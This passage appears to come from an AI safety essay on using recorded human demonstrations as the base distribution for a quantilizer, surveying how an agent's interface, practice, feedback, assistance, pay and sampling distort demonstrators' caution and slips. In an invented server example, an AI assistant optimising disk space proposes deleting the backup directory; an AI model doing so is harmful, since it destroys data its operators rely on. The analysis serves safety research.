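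An earlier METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), tested the effect of new tools on developers who knew the code. They had worked on their repositories for five years on average and made about 1,500 changes to them. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%), whereas the contractors, who didn't know the code, took 5 to 18 times as long. The two studies aren't properly comparable, because the AI tools were optional and nobody had to give up their editor. Still, the difference is so large that unfamiliarity with the code looks like the main cause of the contractors' slowness.

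A direct test would need four groups: maintainers in their own set-up, maintainers in the agent's shell, and contractors in each. Comparing the two groups of maintainers would show how much worse people who know the code perform in the agent's shell, and comparing the two groups of contractors would show whether the drop is larger for people who don't know it.

Slowness can also cause failure when time is limited. A contractor who is 5 to 18 times slower than a maintainer and stops after eight hours completes what the maintainer does in roughly 30 to 95 minutes. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, yet their success rate dropped to one half on tasks of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of this to the pay scheme, which rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more, so a failed attempt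 in such a record may not reflect skill at all.

The contractors were also less consistent judges than the maintainers. When different contractors scored the same fixes, their scores correlated at 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. A company that asks outsiders to decide which demonstrations to keep will get a noisier selection.

A "human baseline" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of how well AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants. The researchers then had 153 people answer such questions under controlled conditions. Of 20 AI models, 13 outperformed people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question,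 but only 6 outperformed people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

Kang and colleagues recommend using the same items, answer options and scoring for people and models, and reporting how long people saw each image and at what size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Anyone publishing demonstrations should also report how long each person had practised on the interface, since a person's first recording may differ greatly from their hundredth.

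### What practice restores

People speed up with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, argued that the same law describes this for many different skills:

$$T(n)=T(1)\cdot n^{-a},$$

where $T(n)$ is the time the $n$-th attempt takes and $a$ describes how fast the person learns. With $a=0.3$, the tenth attempt takes $10^{-0.3}\approx 0.50$ of the time of the first. Every further halving takes ten times as much practice. If the administrator's first clean-up through the agent's shell takes 20 minutes, her tenth takes 10 and her hundredth takes 5.

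Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) disputed this in *The Power Law Repealed*. They fitted curves to data from 475 people in 24 experiments and found that an exponential curve described individual learners better:

$$T(n)=A+(T(1)-A)\,e^{-c(n-1)}.$$

Here $A$ is the best time the person will ever reach, and each attempt removes the same fraction of the time still above $A$. The power law may appear to fit the data only because psychologists averaged over people. In a mixed group, fast learners cause a steep drop at the start and slow learners cause a long tail, so the average can resemble a power law even if nobody in the group follows one.

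For demonstrations, it matters whether people eventually work as well through the agent's interface as they do with their own tools. Suppose the administrator needs 6 minutes for the clean-up with her own tools. The table compares the power law above with an exponential curve that also passes through 20 minutes at the first attempt and 10 at the tenth, but never falls below 8 ($A=8$, $c\approx 0.2$).

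| Attempt | Power law | Exponential with a floor of 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 min | 20.0 min |
| 5 | 12.3 min | 13.4 min |
| 10 | 10.0 min | 10.0 min |
| 20 | 8.1 min | 8.3 min |
| 50 | 6.2 min | 8.0 min |
| 100 | 5.0 min | 8.0 min |

The two curves differ by less than two minutes up to the twentieth attempt, and a real person's times would probably vary by more than that from one attempt to the next. But she reaches her native speed on only one of them, passing it before the hundredth attempt. The pure power law can't hold indefinitely, since it would have her finish the thousandth clean-up in two and a half minutes and keep improving. It needs a floor too, and a few dozen attempts aren't enough to show where that is.

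The robot studies stop well before that. Rayyan and colleagues allowed two minutes of practice, Akash and colleagues allowed 15, and the longest series in the feedback study described below has 30 attempts, so these studies measure what beginners lose. The contractors who browsed the web for OpenAI's WebGPT had much more practice, averaging about 110 demonstrations each. At $a=0.3$, the 110th demonstration would take about a quarter as long as the first.

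Some evidence suggests that a device can cause a loss of skill that practice doesn't remove. The demonstrator in Li and colleagues' study had practised equally with all three methods, and the recordings still differed. Rayyan and colleagues ran a second comparison in which five people picked up objects and opened drawers and cupboards with a simulated robot, using a keyboard, a 3D mouse and a hand-held phone. All five had used the keyboard and the mouse before, and none had used a system like the phone, yet they were fastest with the phone on both tasks. They struggled with rotations on the keyboard, and the 3D mouse remained hard to control at speed. The sample was small, and the paper describes the trials inconsistently (it gives a total of 225, but its other figures multiply to 300), but familiarity clearly didn't make up for a worse device.

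In an older example from industrial psychology, Crossman reported in 1959 that cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years, until they reached roughly the speed of their machines and more practice couldn't help.

Practice may also restore an operator's speed without restoring her native behaviour. After a month with a 3D mouse, for example, she may work very fast but still move one axis at a time. Her movements would then differ from those of her own hand as much as they did on the first day, or more, because she has learned the workaround thoroughly. To find out whether practice restores native behaviour, a researcher would have to compare the actions operators choose as well as their times.

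### Training with feedback

Most of the remedies work, in the sense that people perform better. Each also changes what the recording is a recording of.

In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) gave operators written advice after every attempt. Their system samples the camera picture every 2.5 seconds and uses an AI model to identify which step of the task the operator has reached. It also measures how jerky the movement was, how often the gripper opened and closed, how long the robot stood still, and how close the commands came to their limits. A second model turns these results into advice, such as grasping an object at its far edge so that the other hand has room to take it.

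In a check on 100 recorded attempts, the system flagged 24 of the 28 that an expert considered failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the others. Its feedback took about 43 seconds to arrive, or 20 if the analysis began during the attempt, compared with 15 for a human reviewer.

Three novices then steered a humanoid robot with hand-tracking equipment, doing 30 attempts per task. On the second task, passing an object from one robot hand to the other and dropping it in a bin, the results were:

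| Operator | Feedback | Average time | Major errors per attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 45 s | 2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | No | 72 s | 2.9 | 53% |
| 3 | Yes | 51 s | 1.4 | 87% |

Operator 1 received feedback on the first task and succeeded there 93% of the time. On the second task, without feedback, the same person improved more slowly and often levelled off at a lower standard. That fits the idea that people stop improving when nobody points out their mistakes, though the tasks differed too. Each row of the table covers only one person, so the results could be explained just as well by the third operator being naturally careful. The measurement is also partly circular, because the operator who received advice was learning to avoid the errors counted by the same system that gave the advice. An attempt counted as a success if it had three or fewer errors.

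For a base distribution of human actions, the content of the advice matters more than these statistical worries. Narayanan and colleagues treat standing still and going back to an earlier step as faults, which they often are in a factory. But people also stop when they aren't sure, and go back to check. Operators who learn to avoid both will produce smoother recordings with less human hesitation than before the training. Any training has some of this effect, since trainees bring the trainer's idea of good work into $D$.

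Li and colleagues tried mixing methods as a remedy. They combined a small number of hand-guided recordings with a larger number made with VR controllers, which are less tiring to produce, and reported success rates about 20% higher on average than with either method alone. On the glass-turning task, the mixture reached 75%, compared with 70% for hand-guided data only, a difference of one trial out of 20. The mixture has no natural interpretation as a sample of human behaviour, because the engineer chooses the proportions. If four fifths of the recordings come from VR, habits peculiar to VR get four fifths of the weight.

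### Slowing the world down

When people fail because they can't keep up, a researcher can pause the environment until they act. For Atari-HEAD (2019), Zhang, Walshe and colleagues recorded people playing twenty Atari video games, which normally run at 60 frames per second, too fast for most players to act deliberately. The researchers stopped the game at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding a key down advanced it at 20 frames per second. This gave players time to think without changing the agent's action space, and they scored better than people in earlier studies.

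*HumanVQA* provides a rough measure of how much extra viewing time helps. People who could look at an image for as long as they liked answered correctly 8.8 percentage points more often than people who saw it for 80 milliseconds. Reading the question in advance added another 5.2 points for those with unlimited time, but only 1.8 for the 80-millisecond group.

Extra time doesn't make up for a missing tool, however. V\*, one of the tests, asks about small details in large images, and its published human score is 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. They got only 60.6% right, even though they had the question in advance, no time limit and just two answers to choose between. The comparison is approximate because the published score came from a different procedure and more questions. Still, it suggests that a struggling demonstrator may need another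 tool rather than more time, as an administrator would if she couldn't search a log file.

A slowed recording shows what a person would do in the agent's position with as much time as they wanted, so it leaves out the errors and quick reactions of someone under pressure. This may be more useful than a full-speed recording for an agent that computes much faster than the world changes. The difference is smaller in a shell, which waits for the next command anyway. With a real robot, the method doesn't work for anything that falls, rolls or spills, because only a simulation can pause that motion.

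### Helping the demonstrator with AI

An AI assistant can take over the parts of a task that the interface makes hard. It might turn "show me the ten largest folders" into the right command, or keep a robot's gripper level while the person decides where to move it. If the assistant does only this, the person still makes the choices but makes fewer slips. Limiting the assistant to this role is difficult in practice, because completing a person's command also involves suggesting what the command should be.

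The effect on the range of behaviour can be large. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a programming experiment in which nobody who worked on the first task without AI added more than 660 lines of code. Of the 39 who had AI, four added more than 2,000, and one of those four, who had set out to push the AI to its maximum, added 10,788. Their code wasn't necessarily bad, since the two who added the most also had the highest scores for how easily people can understand it. Those four are just over a tenth of the 39, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that ranked these submissions by length would choose only among theirs. All four submissions were far longer than any written without AI.

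On the server, the consequences could be worse. Without help, 1% of administrators delete the backup directory. Suppose that an assistant, which looks for large folders, proposes this deletion in 20% of sessions, and that administrators accept the proposal a quarter of the time. The share who delete the backups is then

$$0.2\times 0.25+0.8\times 0.01=0.058.$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would delete them 58% of the time instead of 10%. The bound is now relative to administrators with an assistant that was already optimising the same proxy utility as the agent. The demonstrations therefore already contain part of the optimisation that quantilizing was supposed to limit.

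Forbidding AI while recording is becoming difficult. When METR repeated its trial of AI tools, starting in August 2025, it struggled to recruit developers who would work without AI on half of their tasks. One participant compared doing so to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Ten developers from the original trial now worked an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers worked an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR believes the true effect is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain the most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study.

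For these developers, an editor without AI is now the unfamiliar interface. Without a tool they use every day, they would work more slowly and avoid or abandon some tasks. Recordings of their ordinary work would combine what the person did with what the assistant did, but a researcher can at least save the assistant's suggestions, including rejected ones, separately from the person's decisions. In the server example, that log would show that administrators rejected three out of four proposals to delete the backups, which a list of executed commands would omit.

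## Does the interface make people more careful or less?

An administrator who reads an assistant's proposal to delete the backups and rejects it is being careful. If she means to reject it but presses the wrong key, she has made a slip, which is unintentional. People choose to be cautious when they check before acting, wait for a result, ask somebody, or leave a doubtful file alone.

An interface can make people more careful and also cause more accidents. In an invented example, an administrator using her own tools deliberately deletes the backup directory in 1% of sessions and accidentally deletes it in another 0.1%. The agent's shell makes her nervous, so she checks more, and her deliberate deletions fall to 0.5%. But she now has to type every path by hand, and her accidental deletions rise to 1%. Although she is more careful, she deletes the backups in 1.5% of sessions instead of 1.1%.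 A researcher would think the shell had made her reckless if they counted only deletions, or that it had made the recordings safer if they counted only checks.

If the record contains only screens and commands, it omits any caution that doesn't change what the person types, such as a minute's thought before a deletion.

Studies of robot operators, people in virtual-reality experiments and workers in hazardous industries provide evidence on both caution and slips. None of these people were standing in for a language model, so applying the results to people using an agent's shell is an extrapolation.

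### Waiting to see what happened

Delayed feedback makes people more deliberate. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, delayed the signal between an operator's handheld device and the arm it controlled. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement and waited to see its result before making the next one. Each wait lasts about as long as the delay, $d$, so a task that takes time $T_0$ without delay and needs $n$ waits takes about $T_0+nd$. For example, a 20-second job with ten three-second waits takes about 50 seconds.

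Operators probably wait because moving before they can see what is happening works badly, rather than because they fear doing harm. The reason matters little for the base distribution $D$, since the recordings contain more looking either way. Whether the agent will face the same delay matters more, because if it won't, it learns to wait when it doesn't need to.

Delay also gives people a reason to look less often. Ferrell found that completion time depends on the length of the movement sequences operators make without feedback, and longer sequences need fewer waits. Suppose each reply from the agent's console takes ten seconds. An administrator who would normally list a directory before deleting its contents can save ten seconds by joining the two commands on one line, but then she sees the list only after the files are gone. Ferrell's operators mostly chose to wait, but people typing commands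 might not.

Time pressure can remove this kind of caution. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, people steered an industrial robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials, they began to alternate between moving and pausing. The researchers then imposed a time limit and a set pace to counteract the pausing, presumably because it obscured the effect of the delay.

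Software can also do the waiting, as in a controller that Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) design for remotely driven vehicles. The controller applies an act-and-wait strategy on top of the remote operator's commands, and has to cope with delays that vary with network congestion and even the weather. This control engineering work doesn't show whether remote drivers themselves become more careful. But recordings need to keep the controller's waits separate from the driver's, as with a humanoid robot's balance controller.

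An agent's console can make a person work in a similar step-by-step way. An administrator working from Cua's still screenshots may well check the screen after every step, but she can't watch a long deletion as it runs and cancel it halfway.

### Harm at a distance

When an operator uses a joystick to drive a robot into somebody, the robot supplies the force that knocks the person over. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested whether moral judgements are affected by "personal force", meaning force on the victim that comes from a person's own muscles, as in pushing. Using hypothetical dilemmas, they showed that it does influence people's judgements, and they separated its effect from those of touching the victim and being nearby. In further experiments, the effect of personal force depended entirely on whether the harm was intended.

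This is weaker evidence that demonstrators will be careless than it may seem. Deleting a file takes no force with any tool, so moving from a mouse to a shell doesn't change the force involved. And if the effect depends on intention, it shouldn't apply to harm that the administrator doesn't intend, such as the loss of backups she forgot about. The effect is more relevant to a robot operator deciding whether to push a person out of the way.

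Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people judge it worse to push someone in front of a train than to flip a switch that drops them there, even though they tend to regard physical force as morally irrelevant. A demonstrator may therefore sincerely say that the controls didn't affect her decisions when they did.

All of these are judgements about stories. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) compared such judgements with actions in a simulation. It used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. The 40 participants came from a university's psychology pool. Half read this dilemma along with nine others and answered questions about it. The other half put on a headset and stood on a virtual bridge behind the man. After the trolley appeared, they had ten seconds to push him with a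 joystick or do nothing.

Among the readers, 20% called pushing the man acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 70% pushed him. When the team repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 10% of readers said they would push him and 63% of headset users pushed him.

People seem to have done harm more readily because they knew that nobody would get hurt. They weren't indifferent to the virtual dilemma, though, since their hearts sped up by about five beats per minute during it. Experience with computer games didn't predict who pushed, and the joystick doesn't seem to be responsible either. In a separate test with 40 people, those who answered written dilemmas with a joystick chose much the same as those who used a keyboard.

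Francis and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that people pushed because they could see and hear the five potential victims. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because a voice in the headset told participants that they could save the people by pushing the man and that, if they were going to, they should "do it now".

Later experiments mostly found smaller differences. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including the one by Francis and colleagues. The table shows the share of people who sacrificed one person to save several, or said they would.

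| Dilemma and participants | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, 40 psychology participants | 10% | 70% |
| Footbridge, 60 members of the public | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge, 82 people (those asked to push) | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge, 40 people, with a robotic device that pushes back | 41% | 54% |
| Footbridge, 107 people | 31% | 43% |
| Trolley with a switch, 40 people who did both versions | 76% | 95% |
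| Trolley with a switch, 60 people | 77% | 82% |

The difference has the same direction in every row but ranges from 5 to 60 percentage points. One pair of experiments with 178 people found hardly any difference between text and virtual reality in driving dilemmas.

It's also unclear what causes the difference. In the 82-person experiment, 53% of those in virtual reality sacrificed the victim when they had to push her and 55% when they only had to gesture, so personal force made no visible difference. A follow-up that made the consequences of inaction more vivid didn't change people's choices either. In the experiment with the robotic device, participants couldn't see the victims, yet more of them acted than the readers said they would. These results count against Francis and colleagues' explanation.

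Nobody can compare the virtual bridge with a real one, which is the comparison that matters most. The text and headset versions are both artificial, and how well simulators reproduce real behaviour is a separate question. Still, the experiments show that presenting the same choice differently can change the share of people who take a harmful step from one in ten to seven in ten. A company that replaces a graphical map of its disk with a list of directory names should at least check how often people delete each directory with each display.

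How much control people have over an action may also affect how careful they are. In a driving experiment described in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, 15 people felt more responsible when they drove a virtual car themselves than when they rode in a self-driving one. Similarly, an administrator who only approves commands that an agent proposes might feel less responsible than one who types them, but one small driving experiment is weak evidence for that.

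### What people know about the session

An administrator who skips a backup in a sandbox is judging the risk correctly, because her mistakes there hurt nobody. The harm comes later, when an agent trained on her demonstration skips a backup on a live server. The company collecting the demonstrations could encourage more care by letting her believe that the sandbox is a live server, but that would be deceptive.

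It could instead deduct pay for destroyed files, but then it has to list what she mustn't destroy. If it could write a complete list, it could add that list to the agent's score and would have much less need of a quantilizer. A reviewer who inspects the server after each session could penalise unlisted damage, but only if they notice it.

A clock affects caution in less predictable ways. Inspect lets people pause it, so the clock needn't put much pressure on them. Stricter limits change what people choose. In one of the driving-dilemma experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi review, time pressure made people's decisions less consistent. In another, it made people less likely to minimise total harm. In a third, people with 5 seconds to decide sacrificed themselves to spare a pedestrian more often than people with 30 seconds. Researchers therefore can't correct for a clock by assuming that it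 always makes people more reckless.

Contractors paid by the task lose money whenever they stop to check something. Suppose a contractor earns $6 per clean-up and each one takes her 15 minutes, so she makes $24 an hour. If she spends two more minutes on each clean-up confirming that a backup exists, her pay drops to about $21 an hour. WebGPT's contractors earned hourly pay, which avoided this problem but could cause the opposite one, since it rewards needless checks as well as useful ones.

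WebGPT's browser also limits the number of actions. In Nakano and colleagues' example screen, a search, a click, a quotation and a return to the previous page have used four actions, leaving 96. That limit is generous for most questions. With a tighter limit, people would have to weigh looking at a second source against finishing the answer.

The interface may have no command for some careful actions. In Inspect, a person who can't finish a task can enter `task quit`, but UK AISI notes that this submits an empty answer, which will presumably be marked wrong. An administrator who correctly concludes that she can't safely delete anything would then get the same score as one who gave up.

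The missing option changes the rest of the distribution by an amount that the recordings don't reveal. Suppose that 100 administrators come across an unlabelled directory. Ordinarily 30 would ask a colleague, 60 would leave it alone and 10 would delete it. If the console offers no way to ask, the 30 must do something else:

| What the 30 do instead | Share who delete the directory |
|---|---|
| All leave it alone | 10% |
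| Divide in the same proportions as the others | 14% |
| Half delete it | 25% |
| All delete it | 40% |

The people who would have asked are the ones who were unsure, so there is little reason to expect them to choose among the other options in the same proportions as everyone else. A researcher who removed "ask" from the list and rescaled the other probabilities would get 14%, but only by assuming that they do.

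### How often do people slip?

Engineers in hazardous industries have long had to estimate how often people make errors. One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. An assessor picks the closest of nine general types of task, each with a basic probability of failure $P_0$. The assessor then selects the conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier $m_i$, and the assessor judges what proportion $p_i$ of it applies, from 0 to 1. The estimate is

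$$P=P_0\prod_i\big[(m_i-1)\,p_i+1\big].$$

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give maximum multipliers for the probability of an error of about 17 for unfamiliarity with a task and 11 for time pressure. The basic error probability for restoring a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003. If an assessor decides that a quarter of the unfamiliarity effect and a fifth of the time pressure effect apply to an administrator in the agent's shell, the multipliers become $16\times0.25+1=5$ and $10\times0.2+1=3$. The estimated probability of an error is then $0.003\times5\times3=0.045$, or one in 22.

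The multiplier of 17 may be wrong here because it is for an unfamiliar task, and the administrator has cleared many disks. Only the shell is new to her. HEART also has multipliers of up to 6 for having to use a technique opposite to one's usual one and up to 3 for inexperience. With the same proportions, these would give error probabilities of 2.0% and 1.4%. One assessor's estimate could therefore be three times another's just because they described her unfamiliarity differently.

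Bell and Williams checked the multipliers against newer research. They assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data on errors and at least ten people in each experimental condition. They kept 32 of the original 38 conditions, either because new evidence supported them or because nothing new contradicted them, so a multiplier could be kept only because nobody had studied it. Williams's company helped fund the review. Among the changes, they raised the maximum multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings from 1.2 to 3, based on a few studies. This condition could easily apply to a front end whose labels don't match the agent's commands.

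Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART's accuracy in an exercise they reported in 1997. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error rates of thirty tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. The estimates of the ten who used HEART correlated significantly with the true rates, though the researchers thought practitioners could apply the method more consistently. This supports using HEART to identify riskier tasks, but it doesn't confirm that unfamiliarity multiplies errors by 17. NASA evaluated 14 methods, including HEART, and recommended four others, one of which was built on a modified version of HEART. NASA's criteria included practical ones, such as whether American analysts already had experience with a method.

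HEART estimates the probability of failure from any cause, so its figures don't separate slips from bad decisions. For an agent's shell, it is probably most useful as a list of conditions to look for. If a demonstrator works late, under time pressure and with frequent interruptions, a researcher can expect more errors without estimating how many.

### Experts slip at their own terminals

People who know the shell well also make slips. On 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, were trying to repair the standby copy of their main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the copying program produced no meaningful output. This was normal while it waited for the main database, but the instructions didn't make that clear, and the colleague who could have told them was away. One engineer suspected that leftover files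 on the standby machine were to blame and decided to wipe its database directory, but he ran the command on the main machine by mistake.

The machines were named db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com. In its first account, GitLab (2017) reports that he noticed the error after a second or two. By the time he stopped the deletion, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left. He was getting frustrated. At around 11 that night, his time, he had said he would sign off because it was getting late, but the database problems kept him at work.

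He had misdiagnosed the problem, since the leftover files weren't the cause. That mistake in judgement would have done little damage on the standby machine, but he also made a slip and acted on the wrong machine. The regular backups weren't working because the backup program was the wrong version, and the mail system had rejected its error messages. The company recovered most of its data from a copy that one of the engineers had made for another purpose about six hours earlier, but it lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

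Four weeks later, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) tried to remove a few servers from S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer was authorised and was following an established procedure, but entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended. Two essential parts of S3 had to restart completely. S3 took over four hours to return to normal, and other AWS services that store data in it were also disrupted.

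These two famous accidents don't show how often experts slip, because harmless slips are rarely reported publicly. But both happened to professionals doing ordinary work, so a faithful record of native behaviour would also contain slips. To find out how many slips the agent's interface adds, a researcher would need to compare slip rates with and without it.

An agent's console could even have made the GitLab accident worse. The engineer noticed he was on the wrong machine while the deletion was still running, so he could stop it. If a scaffold returns control only when a command has finished, a person working through it can't stop a command partway.

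### Preventing, undoing and marking slips

Asking for confirmation before each deletion wouldn't necessarily have helped GitLab, because the engineer meant to delete a database directory and would have answered yes. A useful prompt has to mention what the person has got wrong, in this case the machine. GitLab planned to change the text at the start of each command line to make its machines easier to tell apart. In an agent's shell, that text is part of the observation $z$, so the same change gives both the person and the agent a chance to notice that they are on the wrong machine.

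People are also likely to stop reading prompts that appear too often. Suppose one deletion in a hundred is a slip and the administrator reads one prompt in five. Even if she recognises every slip whose prompt she reads, she catches only a fifth of them. In the recordings, she then answers yes nearly every time, and an agent trained by behaviour cloning learns to do the same. A prompt that appears only for very large deletions would interrupt her less, and asking her to type the machine's name would at least make her think about it. These are suggestions, and somebody would have to test whether people keep paying attention.

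AWS instead changed the tool, which now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. A slower tool would have helped GitLab too. At one gigabyte per second, it would have deleted only a few gigabytes before the engineer stopped it, though even that can damage a database. A fixed limit covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated, which is why GitLab preferred quick recovery to forbidding particular commands. It points out that a safer delete command would do nothing about the many other ways to lose data.

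If the demonstrator works with safeguards, the agent needs them too. An administrator who knows the tool will stop her from removing too much may check less carefully. An agent that learned from her would then be less careful on a server where nothing stops it.

Undo raises the same problem. If "restore the last deletion" is a command in the agent's action space, the record can show the demonstrator's mistake, when she noticed it and how she repaired it, and the agent can learn all three. But if only the recording software can rewind, as Vivaria can, the demonstrator may take risks that she would never take on a live server. The researcher may also be tempted to keep only the final attempt, which would hide how often people make mistakes.

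A command for declining lets people refuse without abandoning the session. WebGPT's browser has one for nonsensical or controversial questions, so refusals appear in the demonstrations as ordinary actions. But people may use such a command too freely. Nakano and colleagues also let contractors who were comparing two answers flag a question and skip the rest of the comparison. They removed this option towards the end of the project because they felt that contractors were overusing it.

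The server's console could let people decline and give a reason, or ask a colleague who is available to answer. For a quantilizer, the score must also give these actions some credit. Declining frees no disk space, so a score based only on gigabytes freed would rank it last, and the agent would hardly ever decline even if a third of administrators did.

Researchers can also mark slips afterwards if they know what the person meant to do. In the S3 case, the procedure made the purpose of the command clear. An administrator clearing a disk has no such procedure, so the researcher has to ask her, and she may prefer to call a bad decision a slip. Asking before she knows the outcome helps. Inspect's `task note` command lets her record what she intended while she still remembers it.

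Harmless slips are easy to miss. If an administrator types the wrong path and deletes an old temporary file, probably nobody will ask her about it. A company that looks for slips only after something has gone wrong will therefore treat many harmless slips as deliberate choices.

It is also unclear what to do with a slip once somebody has marked it. If the researcher corrects the command, the later screens still show the damage from the original one. If the researcher cuts it out, the later repairs respond to an event missing from the record. The researcher could end the demonstration just before the slip when estimating $D$ and keep the rest as an example of recovery. But this leaves more of the long and difficult tasks out of the estimate, because people have more opportunities to slip in them.

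An unedited copy preserves this information, and the marks make a direct test possible. A researcher could hide the only copy of an important file in a directory that looks disposable, then ask the same administrators to clear similar disks both with their own tools and through the agent's console. The researcher could measure caution by the share who check the directory before deleting it, and slips by the number of commands they mark as unintended before learning the result.

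## Whose behaviour do the demonstrations represent?

Comparing administrators' own tools with the agent's console takes the administrators' ordinary work as the standard. But "what a human would do in the agent's position" could also mean what a newcomer or a trained operator does using the agent's interface, or what a person does with an AI assistant.

### Four possible standards

Suppose the nearly full disk holds a 40 GB directory called "shop-2019", with no note of who owns it. Deleting it without checking always frees 40 GB, so this option ranks highest on the agent's score. The shares in this table are invented.

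| Who demonstrates | Deletes it unchecked | Looks inside first | Asks a colleague | Leaves it alone | Quantilizer deletes it unchecked ($q=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers in the agent's shell | 4% | 26% | not possible | 70% | 40% |
| Trained operators in the agent's shell | 2% | 78% | not possible | 20% | 20% |
| The same operators with their own tools | 1% | 49% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
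| Operators with an AI assistant in the shell | 6% | 84% | not possible | 10% | 60% |

Every row is an accurate record of what some people do, yet the agent's rate of unchecked deletion varies by a factor of six.

Newcomers fit the literal wording best, since nobody has trained them to work the way the developer wants. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. This suits the question of what people in general can do. But no company would give the job of clearing its server to a randomly chosen adult, and many of the 70% who leave the directory alone may do so only because they don't know how to look inside it.

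Trained operators know the commands, so their choices are better evidence of their judgement, and their behaviour is stable enough to measure. But they have also absorbed their trainer's idea of good work, and practice may have made their workarounds permanent. They are also scarce, because somebody has to train them.

The case for demonstrating native behaviour is that companies have long experience of how administrators ordinarily work. They know roughly how often that work ends badly and have accepted that risk. Nobody has that experience with administrators confined to an agent's shell. The drawback is that some native actions, such as asking a colleague, have no equivalent in the shell.

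*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how much of native behaviour carries over to agents. The researchers recorded 48 freelancers doing 16 computer tasks, three people per task, with whatever software they liked, and gave the same tasks to four AI agent systems. People and agents shared 83% of broad steps, such as cleaning the data and then making the slides, almost always in the same order. Their detailed steps were much less similar. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work, while people mostly clicked. The agents' detailed steps matched 34.9% of the time with people who also used programs, and 7.1% with people who didn't. A plan taken from native behaviour may therefore suit an agent even when the individual actions don't.

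Skilled workers in the study often checked their intermediate results, and did so more when a program had produced the output. Someone editing a document on screen sees each change as they make it, so they have less need to check afterwards. Native work that is converted into commands may therefore lack the checks that a person typing those commands would have added.

About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools, which the researchers neither required nor forbade. Unaided workers' workflows matched each other 84.0% of the time. The workflows of people who used AI for particular steps matched the unaided ones 76.8% of the time, but those of people who handed the whole task to an AI matched only 40.3% of the time. That last figure rests on about three people, because roughly twelve used AI and three quarters of them used it only for particular steps. The difference still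 makes sense, because someone who reviews a finished AI solution contributes much less of the recorded behaviour than someone who does the task and asks an AI for one command.

For a quantilizer, the most defensible standard is probably the behaviour of a person who has practised until the shell no longer gets in the way. The company should check that person's plans against the same person's native behaviour. If 40% of people would normally ask a colleague, the company should find out what those people did in the shell.

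### Who ends up in the sample

A company records only the people who apply, pass its tests and stay, whichever standard it picks. WebGPT's recruits had all passed a paid trial, and their instructions stressed relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy references. Nakano and colleagues preferred to compare the model's answers with their contractors' rather than Reddit's, partly because they could keep the contractors' intentions and effort consistent. This was sensible for their purpose, but people outside a paid project vary a lot in effort, and a base distribution should capture some of that variation.

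The five most productive contractors supplied around half of WebGPT's data. This figure includes comparisons between answers as well as demonstrations, so their share of the demonstrations alone may differ. If it was also half, and the five contributed equally, each supplied 10% of the demonstrations, while the other 51 contractors averaged about 1% each. Suppose one of the five always quoted the first plausible-looking page, and the agent's score rewarded speed. That habit would have a base probability of 10%, and a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would always follow it. If all 56 contractors had contributed equally, its base probability would be 1.8%, and the quantilizer would follow it 18% of the time.

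Language models pick up the habits of prolific contributors. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets that paid workers had written for training and testing such models. In one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and a single person wrote 24% of them. A model learned to recognise that person's questions, scoring 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Models trained without the questions of five less productive writers were 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate on those questions than on a random selection.

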